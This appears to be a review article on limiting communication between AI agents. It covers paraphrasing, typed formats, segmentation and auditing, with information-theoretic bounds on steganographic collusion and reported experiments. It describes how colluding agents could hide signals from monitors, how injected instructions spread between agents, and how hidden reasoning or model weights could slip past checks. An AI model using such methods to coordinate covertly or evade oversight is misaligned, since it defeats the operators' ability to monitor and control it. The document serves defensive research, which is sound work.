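# Restricting, Paraphrasing and Auditing Messages Between AI Agents

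## Messages between AI agents and four ways to limit them

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, on behalf of a person or another program. In a multi-agent deployment, several agents divide up one job and send each other requests and results, mostly without a person reading each message. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies often split large assignments this way to finish them faster, according to *What a group of AI agents talked about* in The Indian Express.

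*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that interact directly or by changing an environment they share. Ordinary networked programs exchange data through rigidly defined interfaces, but agents mostly write to each other in free-form language. This lets them handle tasks that nobody specified in detail and also makes their messages hard to police. *SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026; the title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review) counts participants by whether others can address them separately, not by the number of underlying models. Five agents running on copies of one model are therefore five participants, while a single agent that samples its model five times and keeps the best answer is one.

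### A software team as an example

Suppose a company wants to add refunds to its booking website and gives the job to four agents. A planner splits the work into tasks, two coders write the program, and a tester runs it and reports what fails. Payments go through an outside supplier, so the planner also exchanges messages with the supplier's agent to find out how the supplier handles refunds. People set the goal and review the finished feature.

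Working teams look much like this. *Building effective human-agent teams*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents that maintain a codebase together by planning, writing code, reviewing changes and reporting status. Anthropic's coding tool also has an experimental team feature, described in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. A lead agent starts several teammates, which share a task list. Each teammate has a mailbox and can write to any other by name without going through the lead.

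The supplier's agent is different because the company did not choose its model or instructions and cannot read its logs. Agents with different owners have already begun to talk to each other. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces a post by a man who had his personal agent ask his sister's agent for her Netflix code.

### Where messages travel

A channel is anything through which one agent can affect what another agent reads, whether or not anyone meant it for messages. The most obvious channel is a direct message, such as the planner asking a coder for a refund form. Shared files and memory are also channels. For example, the tester may find a comment that a coder left in the program. Yang and colleagues treat shared files and memory separately from message transfer because written state outlasts the exchange that produced it. A note in a shared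 file can influence an agent that joins the team a week later.

Tool results are easier to overlook. When the tester runs the program, it reads whatever the program prints. A coder wrote the code that prints this output, so the coder can communicate with the tester without sending a message.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, put all of this into one formal model. An agent is a function:

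(actions, reply) = agent(context, inputs)

An agent's context is what it has accumulated so far. Its inputs include a user's query, tool results and text retrieved from a database. Its actions are tool calls and messages to other agents, so one agent's output becomes part of what the next one reads. A language model takes in all of this as text, which blurs the line between data and instructions, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe.

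The company needs a common protocol to communicate with the supplier's agent. One option is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the protocol's four objects. The planner first fetches an agent card, a public file that lists what the supplier's agent can do and how to reach it. It then sends a message, which usually opens a task with an identifier and a status, and the finished task yields an artifact such as a document. The protocol treats the supplier's agent as opaque, so the planner sees the card and the progress of the task but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. The supplier's agent may well use the Model Context Protocol, a related standard for how agents use tools, but the company wouldn't see this. An A2A message can hold text, raw bytes, a link or structured data, so adopting the protocol does little by itself to restrict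 what the two agents exchange.

Any of these routes can also serve as a covert channel, which carries information its designers did not intend. The best-known way to create one is steganography, in which the sender hides a message inside another that looks innocent.

### Four harms

Hidden coordination comes first because it is the hardest to see. Agents collude when they coordinate towards a goal that their operator did not set and would not approve. For example, the two coders could use the wording of routine status notes to agree to approve each other's faulty code. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a message m a public meaning Γ(m), which anyone can read, and a hidden payload σ(m), which only the colluding agents can interpret. A supervisor who reads every word still recovers only Γ(m). Yang and colleagues class the damage as a loss of independence, since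 the two coders' approvals are no longer separate checks. They also warn against inferring collusion from agreement alone. Two coders that share a model and a source of information may make the same mistake without colluding.

Injected instructions can spread from agent to agent. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but that makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, the supplier's reply contains an order to weaken the login check, and the planner passes it on to both coders. The supplier's agent has no permission to edit the company's program, but the coders do. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party with few permissions gets one with more permissions to act for it. Ji and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege and count any action, including sending a message, as an escalation if it goes beyond the minimum that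 the user's request requires. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody has the list of minimum actions in advance.

Agents can also leak private data without an attacker being involved. For example, the planner might copy a customer's payment record into a question for the supplier's agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe how an agent with access to sensitive material writes a summary, plan or tool call that an agent without that access then reads. This can happen because the access rules apply to the original record but not to text derived from it.

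Agents can also copy each other's honest errors. For example, the tester misreads a failed test as a pass, the coders build on that result, and the planner reports that refunds work. This repetition is a problem because agents that check each other's work can mistake a repeated claim for independent confirmation.

Several of these can occur in one run. For example, an injected instruction may end up in a shared file, be mistaken for a team decision and cause a leak. Agents have also communicated in unintended ways in real incidents.

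### What each measure does, and what it leaves alone

Operators have four main ways to limit messages between AI agents. They can rewrite the messages, allow only narrow formats, cut links between agents, or record and check what is sent. The table matches these measures to the harms.

| Measure | Hidden coordination | Spreading instructions | Leaked private data | Copied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
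| Paraphrasing | Main target | Little effect if the order is in plain words | Little effect | No effect; can add errors |
| Typed formats | Narrows the channel | Main target | Main target | A wrong value in a valid field passes |
| Segmentation | Works only if no other channel remains | Main target: limits reach | Limits who can receive the data | Limits who can copy the error |
| Auditing | Misses what looks innocent | Can flag it | Can flag it, perhaps too late | Can trace the source |

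A paraphraser is a model placed between two agents that rewrites each message while trying to keep its meaning. If the coders hide a secret in their choice of words, the rewriting removes it by replacing those words. But a faithful paraphraser preserves an order to weaken the login check, a customer's card number or a false test result, because these are part of the meaning. It also preserves a signal carried by the content, such as which of several true facts a coder chooses to mention. An operator can tell the same model to strip out names or commands, but then it is also working as a filter, and testing one function doesn't show whether the other works.

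A typed message contains only fields with fixed kinds of value, such as a number, a yes/no or a choice from a list, as specified in a written schema. If the tester may send only a test number, "pass" or "fail", and one of twelve error codes, no field can hold an injected sentence or a customer's address. An ordinary program can reject any message that breaks the schema, without relying on a model's judgement. However, a mistaken "pass" is still valid, and colluding agents can still signal through their choice among permitted values, though at a lower rate. Adding even one free-text field, such as "comments", removes most of the benefit.

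This measure suits some working relationships better than others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, from agents that treat each other as long-lived peers. A test report belongs to the first pattern, but an argument between two coders about how to design the refund form does not fit into twelve codes.

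Segmentation divides the network into parts with few or no links between them. This changes the topology, the pattern of links that determines which agent can send messages to which. If all five agents in the example can reach one another, there are 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 links. If the other four can reach only the planner, 4 links remain, and the supplier's messages reach a coder only if the planner forwards them. Whatever the planner forwards arrives intact, and the planner becomes the only agent whose failure exposes all the others. Cutting message links also achieves little if both coders can still write to the same folder, so an operator has to segment files and tools too.

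Auditing relies on audit logs and monitors. An audit log is a lasting record of who sent what to whom, and when, kept for later checking. A monitor is a program or model that reads messages or other traces and flags suspicious ones. Some monitors work before delivery. In one mode of Anthropic's coding tool, a classifier reviews each message between agents, and blocked messages never reach the recipient. Other monitors read the log afterwards, when the supplier may already have the customer's record. Auditing is the only one of these measures that can trace a copied error back to the test that the tester misread, but this depends on the log naming the right agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that most current deployments let agents reuse the credentials of a person or a service account. In that case, the log may not show which agent acted. Well-made steganography can also get past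 any monitor that only reads messages.

Combining measures helps with some of these gaps. But Yang and colleagues stress that blocking one step of an attack does not protect the system if the attacker can get the same result another way.

### How to tell whether a measure works

Three quantities recur in tests of these measures. One is the number of hidden bits that survive, where a bit is the information in a single yes/no choice. If a coder can end a status note in any of eight equally natural ways, its choice of ending can carry 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. In general, N endings can carry log₂ N bits. A paraphraser that always writes its own ending reduces this to zero, while one that maps the eight endings onto two recognisable versions leaves 1 bit. Channel capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a channel can reliably carry per message or per unit of text. An experiment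 usually measures less than this, because it records only how much one particular pair of agents got through.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) measures how useful hidden content is, which a count of bits does not show. Its measure, the steganographic gap, is the difference between the information that the receiver can use and the information that an overseer can use. A paraphraser can shrink the gap by destroying the hidden content for the receiver or by making it plain to the overseer. Both count as success, even though the receiver still gets the content in the second case.

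Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim in a test. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attacker sends 20 messages in one run and one works, the rate is 5 percent per message and 100 percent per run. Yang and colleagues conclude that rates from different benchmarks are not comparable unless the unit and the success condition match. A single end-to-end rate also leaves out where each attack stopped. An injected order counts as a failed attack whether the planner ignored it or it reached three agents before a monitor caught it. It also matters whether the attackers knew about the defence and had a chance to adapt to it.

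Task performance is how well the system does its intended work, measured for example by tasks completed or quality ratings. Testers run the same tasks with and without the defence. If the software team finishes 40 of 50 features with free messages and 34 with typed ones, the typed format has lowered the completion rate by 12 percentage points. The other two figures mean little without this comparison, because an operator who blocks every message also gets zero hidden bits and a zero attack success rate. Part of the loss often comes from false positives, which are legitimate messages or actions that the defence stops.

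The four methods also differ in how much delay and computing they add. A paraphraser adds a model call to every message. If the team exchanges 200 messages one after another and each rewrite takes three seconds, the job runs ten minutes longer. Checking a schema adds almost no delay or computing. Segmentation needs little computing of its own but can turn one message into two, because a coder must now go through the planner to reach the tester. A monitor that uses a language model needs computing for every message it reads, and detailed logs of a large system take up a lot of storage. All of this adds to the system's existing computing needs. Anthropic notes that the use of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, already grows in proportion to the number of teammates.

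### What the evidence can establish

Mathematical theory can set limits that hold for every agent satisfying its assumptions, but experiments are needed to show whether present agents come near those limits. A controlled experiment changes one thing, such as the paraphraser, and can show that this change caused a difference in the results, at least for the models and tasks tested. A single agent might have produced the same failure as a group, so Yang and colleagues ask for a comparison with a matched single-agent run where one makes sense, or with a run that alters the link in question.

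Simulations let researchers try many more topologies than they could practically build. The results depend on the assumed chance that an agent passes something on. Laboratory studies in which agents communicate freely can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use. An incident proves that something happened outside the laboratory, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the uneventful runs. Official guidance records the judgement of people who run or inspect such systems, sometimes before anyone has tested it directly.

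According to Yang and colleagues, current benchmarks mostly use a fixed set of agents whose trust relationships are settled before the run begins. This limits much of the experimental work, because the setup describes the planner, the coders and the tester fairly well but the supplier's agent much less well. The supplier's agent can be changed by its owner at any time without the company being told.

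## How much a restricted channel can still carry, in theory

The company in the software example has to work with a supplier's agent that it cannot inspect. Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a program with confidential data (the customer) that uses someone else's program (the service) to process it. The customer wants the result without the service's owner learning anything about the data, but the owner needs a copy of the bill.

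### An honest-looking bill

Suppose the service charges for computing time, and any total from $100.00 to $109.99 would look reasonable. The service can choose among 1,000 totals, so each bill can carry log₂ 1,000, or almost 10, bits. It picks the total that stands for some piece of the customer's data, and the service's owner, who knows the code, decodes it. The customer has no way to recompute the bill. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could cut such a leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

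He proposed masking to reduce leakage to zero. Under masking, the customer determines everything the service sends out. If the service publishes its prices, the customer can work out the bill, and the service can only accept or reject the job, as with a purchase order. Masking works for bills but not for messages whose content only the sender knows, such as a test result.

Lampson also listed less obvious routes. A service could lock and unlock a file that another program is trying to open, or slow down the whole machine in a pattern that another program can measure. The second route is noisy, but a suitable code gets information through it as long as the service has any effect on the machine. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such route in a system of even moderate complexity, and a team of agents with shared files and web tools is much more complex than that. For customers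 who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of leaving the channel open and bounding its capacity, as typed messages do.

He used "covert channel" only for routes that nobody meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine, and called the bill a "legitimate" channel. Under today's broader definition, the misused bill is also a covert channel.

### A warden who reads every message

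Lampson's customer cannot tell whether the bill is right. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) considers an overseer that can check more. The problem came from systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The host of the communication channel can decrypt every message and check that it contains only what the parties agreed to, but it cannot forge messages because it lacks the encryption key.

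The sender can still cheat. In Simmons's simplest example, two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message. The host decrypts whichever one arrives and finds the message it expected. The receiver also decrypts it, but notes which of the two ciphertexts arrived and so gains one hidden bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He showed that some digital signature schemes can carry as many hidden bits as open ones. J. M. Pollard soon broke one of the two schemes Simmons had used, but this did not affect the general idea.

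Cryptographers usually describe the problem with a story about two prisoners who may write to each other only if a warden can read the letters. The warden learns what each letter means but not why the sender chose that wording. In ordinary language, most messages can be worded in far more than two ways.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave a way to measure how well such a message hides. He compared two probability distributions: P_C, for the messages that an innocent sender would produce, and P_S, for the messages of a sender with something to hide. A scheme is ε-secure if

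D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(c) · log₂ [P_C(c) / P_S(c)] ≤ ε

where the sum runs over every possible message c. In words, take each message, divide the innocent sender's probability of sending it by the other sender's, take the logarithm, and average the results over innocent traffic. If both senders produce every message equally often, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. A warden who sees only the messages can then do no better than guess.

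Cachin showed that when the divergence ε is small but positive, a warden who never makes a false accusation misses at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the altered messages. With ε = 0.1 bits, that is 93 percent. However, divergence adds up over a long correspondence. If each of 100 independent messages has a divergence of 0.1 bits, the total is 10 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls to 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

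*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this to agents with different owners, where a monitor sees messages, tool calls and timing but not the models' internals. The share of colluding traffic it detects cannot exceed its false-alarm rate plus √(ε/2), with ε in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If ε is 0.005 and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent traffic, it can detect at most 6 percent of colluding traffic. If it sees only a quarter of the messages, the limit falls to 3.5 percent, assuming that each message contributes separately to the divergence.

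Hiding more bits in messages generally makes them look less innocent, so agents must communicate slowly to avoid detection. Ghanem infers that there is a rate of hidden communication below which no outside monitor does meaningfully better than chance, and that access to more tools changes this rate in the colluders' favour. However, this limit on detection applies to whatever batch of traffic the monitor judges at once. By Cachin's result, the divergence from innocent traffic grows with the batch unless the imitation is perfect, so a slow channel that goes undetected in a day's traffic may be detectable in a year's.

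Cachin warned that much depends on how innocent traffic is described. If prisoners normally exchanged strings of random bits, encrypted letters would blend in perfectly, but no warden would allow such an exchange. Agent operators have a similar problem because they rarely know what innocent traffic between their agents looks like in enough detail to calculate ε.

### Counting the bits in a typed message

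A ceiling on capacity avoids this problem, because it does not depend on what innocent messages look like. Suppose the tester may send the planner one of 8 error codes, a whole number from 0 to 100 for progress, and a yes/no for whether the program runs. The most that one message can carry is

log₂ 8 + log₂ 101 + log₂ 2 = 3 + 6.66 + 1 = 10.66 bits

Counting whole messages gives the same figure. There are 8 × 101 × 2 = 1,616 possible messages, and log₂ 1,616 is 10.66, so fifty messages carry at most about 533 bits. The limit holds for any code, even if the two agents share a secret key, because the receiver cannot distinguish more than 1,616 cases per message.

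The limit also holds regardless of what the sender has read. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents under verifiable rules, uses this to separate private from public work. An agent without private data draws up a menu of N options, and an agent with private data picks one. The pick carries at most log₂ N bits, so a choice from 256 options reveals no more than 8 bits, even if the second agent has read the entire payroll. *L3M* also limits how much an agent reads, since it cannot leak more of a private record than it took in. The leak is therefore capped by the total read or the total sent, whichever is smaller.

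These calculations are correct only if they include everything the receiver can observe. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) counts a rejected message as one more possible value, so a boundary that admits D values has a capacity of log₂(D + 1). The extra value hardly changes the capacity for 1,616 values, but it raises a single yes/no field from 1 bit to 1.58. Timing can add more. If the planner can see in which second of a minute a message arrived, the tester can send another log₂ 60 = 5.9 bits, more than half of what the fields carry. Delivering messages at fixed times would remove these extra bits.

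Free text has no comparable ceiling. A language model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. *Beyond tokens* (2026) puts the most that one token can carry at about 15 to 17 bits, which is more than the tester's entire typed message can carry. A note of 200 tokens could carry 3,000 bits or more, and a longer note could carry more. For this reason, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which ranks message types by how much information they can hold, treats yes/no answers and listed choices as bounded and strings of text as unbounded. Some researchers have agents exchange the numbers inside their models instead of words. *Beyond tokens* puts the raw capacity of one such set of numbers at more than 40,000 bits.

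A coder that used all 15 bits per token would write gibberish, which any monitor would notice. Text that has to pass as normal can carry at most its entropy, which is the average amount of choice that normal writing leaves open. If that were one bit per token, the 200-token note could still hide 200 bits, as much as 19 of the typed messages. Experiments are needed to measure how much hidden information survives a paraphraser and how well typed fields keep out injected instructions.

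### What an outside checker must know

An operator can reduce the maximum amount of hidden information that free text can carry by checking how a model produced the text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls a model's server and hides the model's weights (the numbers that define it) in ordinary answers to users.

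The defence relies on being able to reproduce a model's output. For each position, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, then draws one using random numbers determined by a starting value, the seed. A second computer with the same model, settings and seed should draw the same tokens, though rounding differences between machines make this slightly unreliable. The checker reruns a sample of past answers and accepts only tokens that an honest run could plausibly have drawn. If it would accept k tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂ k bits there. In these experiments, k was greater than 1 at about 2 percent of positions, and the attacker could send nothing at the rest.

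Rinberg and colleagues prove their most general bound for an attacker whose partner also knows the seed. If the checker rejects any answer whose average surprise reaches τ bits per token, an accepted answer of ℓ tokens carries at most ℓ × τ bits. They expect a determined attacker to get close to this limit. They also cite a result by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn that if ordinary cryptography is possible, some hidden code nearly fills the available capacity and evades any efficient checker.

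A tighter bound applies if the partner does not know the seed and the attacker has little time to search for convenient answers. If a fraction p of positions leave a choice of q tokens, the attacker gets little more than p × log₂ q bits per token. With p = 0.02 and q = 2, this is 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in an answer of 500 tokens, which is about as much as one of the tester's typed messages carries. Rinberg and colleagues also give a formula for servers that receive their random numbers one token at a time. At the same values it yields about 0.86 bits per token, a far looser bound, although they present it as the strongest of the three.

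On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the checks limited the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. An attacker who could otherwise steal a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

All of this holds only if the checker has the exact model, code and sampling settings, the seed for every answer, and a complete log that nobody can alter. The attacker must not be able to influence the random numbers or predict which answers the checker will rerun. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, 460 picked at random will include at least one of them with 99 percent probability, but an attacker who knew the picks would hide data only in the other answers. There must also be no side channels, such as timing.

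A company that runs its own coders on its own machines could meet these conditions for them, but not for the supplier's agent, because it has neither that agent's model nor its seeds. The method also doesn't detect a model that leaks information through its normal operation, as Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge. If a coder chooses its words to signal to another coder, rerunning the model with the same seed will produce the same words, and the check will pass.

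*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor who can't rerun the sender can't always tell from the messages alone whether they leak private information. The paper assumes the auditor knows exactly how often an authorised agent sends each message and how often each private fact occurs, but not which fact lay behind which message. Suppose a private yes/no fact and a harmless feature of the wording each go either way half the time. The wording leaks nothing if the two are unrelated, and a full bit if they always match. The auditor sees the same even mixture of wordings in both cases, so it can't tell them apart however many messages it sees.

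The uncertainty disappears only when, for any given task, either the message or the remaining private facts can't vary. Pandey and colleagues therefore recommend converting every message to a single standard form for its task content. In their example, an agent reads an incident report and names one of 16 destinations. Counting the possible destinations gives a limit of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. But a correct destination depends only on the task, so only mistakes can reveal anything else. Pandey and colleagues show that the message's information about an evenly split private fact, in bits, is then at most twice the error rate. If 1.4 percent of destinations are wrong, the limit is 0.028 bits, even if sender and receiver share a key. To rely on this figure, an operator has to know the true error rate, which means checking destinations against the reports.

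### When one bit is enough

Operators limit bits because they want to limit harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a limit on bits need not limit harm when there is a capable agent at each end of the channel. He takes Lampson's story and replaces the service and its owner with agents that learned their behaviour from training. His argument runs as follows:

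1. Some capacity always remains. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a trained agent will do, so the customer can't certify the agent or close every covert channel. Narrowing a channel reduces its capacity, but a channel that still does useful work carries more than zero bits.
2. The sender is strategic, which means that it can work out which facts would be most useful to the receiver. An ordinary program that leaks has no reason to prefer a credit score to a random fragment of the same file.
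3. Sender and receiver share background knowledge. Each can therefore predict, without exchanging a message, which fact the other will regard as the important one. Game theorists call such an obvious meeting place a Schelling point.
4. Some very damaging facts are short. Whether someone has a particular diagnosis, or is likely to default on a loan, is a single yes or no, however long the full record is.
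5. The channel therefore only has to carry the answer, because both agents already know the question.

For example, the planner in the software team may know whether the company has a second payment supplier. If the planner colluded with the current supplier's agent, a one-bit message would be enough to tell the supplier whether it could safely raise its price. A typed message of 10.66 bits has more than enough capacity for this.

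Researchers who study quantitative information flow already weigh leaks by their value to an attacker, and Schroeder de Witt does not claim to have discovered that some bits matter more than others. In the information-flow models, though, the analyst specifies in advance what the attacker values, whereas agents can find the most damaging fact for themselves.

He also grants that a capacity limit still supports a conclusion about harm if the operator can establish any one of three conditions:

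- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the average number of bits needed to state it.

The condition on capacity is weaker than it looks. An evenly split yes/no fact has an entropy of 1 bit, so a channel that carries half a bit about it would meet the condition. Yet half a bit is enough for the receiver to guess right 89 percent of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, writing that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the fact. The standard form of Pandey and colleagues comes close, at 0.028 bits for a single message. But if the private fact stays the same across messages, 36 of them could in principle add up to the whole bit. Rare facts are harder to protect because they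 have less entropy. A diagnosis that applies to one person in a hundred has only 0.08 bits.

### Testing the argument

The argument has least force where the harm needs many bits, as Schroeder de Witt accepts. With typed messages of 10.66 bits each, the minimum number of messages varies enormously:

| What leaks | Bits | Typed messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no fact | 1 | 1 |
| A 16-digit card number | 53.2 | 5 |
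| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 25 |
| A one-terabyte model | 8 trillion | About 750 billion |

A limit of 50 messages makes it practically impossible to steal the model through this channel, but it does not protect the card number or the key. A limit of 10 messages would also protect the key, because about 149 of its 256 bits would stay unknown, far too many to find by trial and error. Capacity limits are therefore worth having, provided the operator bases them on a list of what the agent knows.

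Agents that share no convention have to send more bits. If the receiver could connect a "yes" with any of 1,000 questions, the sender also has to identify the question, which takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, more bits. The total of 11 bits is slightly too much for one typed message but fits easily into two. This assumes that both agents number the questions the same way. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same obvious choices in coordination games, and he concludes that the shared knowledge his argument needs is plausible. Other evidence, which he calls preliminary and some of which is unpublished, suggests that agents acting independently depend on shared documents, repeated contact and common knowledge to settle on compatible schemes. Two coders running on the same model and working in the same folder have all of these, but the planner and the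 supplier's agent may have much less in common, at least at the start.

A more general objection is that better models also make better overseers. Schroeder de Witt replies that the two sides do not gain equally. A stronger overseer gets better at reading messages, probing agents and narrowing channels, but agents can respond by obfuscating, by authenticating their partners so that an overseer cannot pose as one, and by saving the remaining bits for the most damaging fact. This is a reasonable account of why an overseer's progress might not help, but he does not prove that it won't. A more capable overseer could also list the damaging facts in advance and keep them from the sender. The limit on intake in *L3M* serves this purpose, because an agent that never reads the diagnosis cannot leak it, however strategic the agent is. Lampson's customer did not have this option, because the service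 needed the data to do its job, but many agents have access to far more than their job requires.

Overseers can also watch what happens after a message is sent. If the supplier raises its price the day after a routine status report, someone at the company may notice. Schroeder de Witt agrees that this could help when the effects become visible in time to prevent the harm. Timing matters more for a disclosed diagnosis than for a price rise, because only the price rise can be reversed.

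### What only experiments can settle

A capacity of 10.66 bits is the most that the fields allow two agents to pass, whether or not they would ever collude. The calculation doesn't measure how likely they are to collude, which depends on how developers trained them and what they stand to gain in a particular task.

It is also unclear whether agents could use such a hidden channel. The code in Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's result exists mathematically, but Rinberg and colleagues describe it as inefficient to run. An agent would need a code that it could use while doing other work and that its partner could decode. Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary evidence that tool-using agents may be able to build secure hidden channels from published descriptions.

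Several quantities in the formulas also lack measured values. Ghanem has not yet run the experiment that would locate the rate below which monitors fail. Rinberg and colleagues do not know how many positions an attacker could open up by choosing prompts for that purpose, so their 2 percent may be too low. No theorem gives the divergence between two coders' honest and dishonest status notes, so someone has to collect both kinds and compare them.

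## Experiments on paraphrasing messages

An operator who paraphrases every message, honest or dishonest, does not need to know what innocent messages look like. Paraphrasing works only if the new version keeps the original's meaning but little of its wording. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well models do this.

### The route of a rewritten message

Suppose a coder in the software team has finished the refund form and wants to tell the tester. With a paraphraser in place, the message travels as follows:

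1. The coder sends it to a server that the company controls. This has to be the only route to the tester, or the rewriting achieves little.
2. The server passes the text to the paraphraser, a separate model with no access to the coder's private notes.
3. The paraphraser writes a new version. Depending on the design, it sees the message alone or also the request that the message answers.
4. A further check may compare the two versions and reject a rewrite that has lost a fact.
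5. The server delivers the new version and stores the original where no agent can read it.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tried both designs from step 3. They instructed the context-free paraphraser to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. The context-aware paraphraser also received the user's question, and they instructed it to keep only what was relevant to answering it, so it drops true but irrelevant statements as well as rewording.

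Messages about programs leave a paraphraser much less freedom. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates the users of coding agents, the rewriting instructions require every fact, figure, file name, command, identifier and error message to stay the same. A question must remain a question, and the speaker must sound exactly as sure as before. The rewriter may not even add a word like "still" or "again", because that would imply something about the problem's history. These instructions were written for a simulation rather than a defence, but a software team's paraphraser would need very similar ones.

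A signal carried by the choice of facts survives any faithful rewriting. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) sets a limit on such signals by splitting the act of writing into two steps. The sender first chooses a meaning, such as a fact to report, and then chooses words for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and picks fresh words without regard to the old ones. Any two notes with the same meaning then lead to the same rewrites equally often, so the receiver can't work out which of them the sender wrote. The choice of meaning still gets through, which gives an upper limit:

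hidden capacity after ideal paraphrasing ≤ H(meaning)

where H(meaning) is the entropy of the sender's choice of what to say. For example, suppose the coder could truthfully report any of 8 facts and could word each one in 16 ways, all equally likely. That is 3 bits of choice in the meaning and 4 in the wording. An ideal paraphraser removes the 4 bits and leaves up to 3. Better rewriting cannot lower this figure.

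*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* predicts that real senders will on average fall short of the limit, partly because language is ambiguous. "She has wings" may describe a bird or be a metaphor, and a receiver loses some of the signal if it can't tell which is meant. Real paraphrasers also fall short of the ideal, because the words they choose depend on the words they read.

### The 2023 measurements

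Roger and Greenblatt were mainly concerned with a single model hiding steps of its reasoning from whoever reads its working, though they noted that the same ability would let copies of a model communicate secretly. They first showed that hidden content can be useful to a model. After they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to conceal an intermediate step in ordinary-looking text, its answers matched the user's political views 80 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a version that answered directly. The training failed in two of six runs. They also thought it unlikely that models of the time hid reasoning on their own when solving maths and logic problems.

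They therefore built six hiding schemes themselves instead of waiting for models to invent codes, and tested paraphrasing against them. The schemes used programs that could call language models. In each trial, an encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. GPT-4 judged the quality of both the original and rewritten answers against a reference answer. The questions were 256 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 maths problems from AQUA-RAT.

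The paraphraser was deliberately weaker than GPT-4, which wrote many of the answers. A stronger model is more likely to understand any hidden content and carry it over into the new text. A weaker model may still paraphrase well enough, since rewording a good answer is often easier than writing one.

Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from f, the share of hidden strings that the decoder recovered without error:

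C = n − f · log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) · log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

Here n is the length of the string in bits. If every string arrives intact, f is 1 and C equals n. If n is 30 and only 1 string in 20 arrives intact, C is about 1.2 bits per answer. The formula counts a string with a single error as completely lost, so it slightly underestimates the capacity. Two other ways of estimating the capacity led to much the same conclusions.

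Before rewriting, some schemes hid several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Rewriting almost always cut this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that harmed the answers most got more than 1 bit through. Three bits per kilobyte is a tiny fraction of the entropy of ordinary text. Answers by Llama 2, a model from Meta, averaged 783 bits of entropy on AlpacaEval, or about 615 bits per kilobyte.

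However, this figure depends on more than the paraphraser. Suppose a scheme hides n bits in a part of the text that the decoder and the paraphraser each notice with probability q. The bits get through when the decoder notices them and the paraphraser doesn't, so the average capacity is roughly n × q × (1 − q). With n = 30 and q = 0.5, that is 7.5 bits per answer. To reduce this leakage, Roger and Greenblatt had another model penalise answers that looked suspicious. One scheme that they adapted to this penalty still got an average of 2 bits through without being penalised.

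They also tested no schemes that exploited the particular paraphraser's weaknesses, because they reasoned that an operator could train the paraphraser after the other model was finished. But their own paraphraser was an ordinary model with a short instruction, and an operator who uses the same setup hasn't done that training.

Rewriting lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 8 percent on AlpacaEval, but on AQUA-RAT the loss was very small compared with the difference between the two models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's context-aware rewrites kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. They also scored higher than answers for which GPT-3.5-Turbo saw only GPT-4's final result and had to write new reasoning, so it was not simply solving the problems again.

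The AQUA-RAT result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge rated how good the reasoning appeared and ignored whether the final answer was correct. In one example from the paper, the original answer multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser changed this to 1/208, which is correct but isn't what the first model wrote. A similar correction would be a problem if the tester's program printed a wrong total, because the coders need to see the error.

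Both OpenAI models are now several generations old. Roger and Greenblatt warned that the method might work less well if the best models became much more capable than the best ones that were safe to use as paraphrasers.

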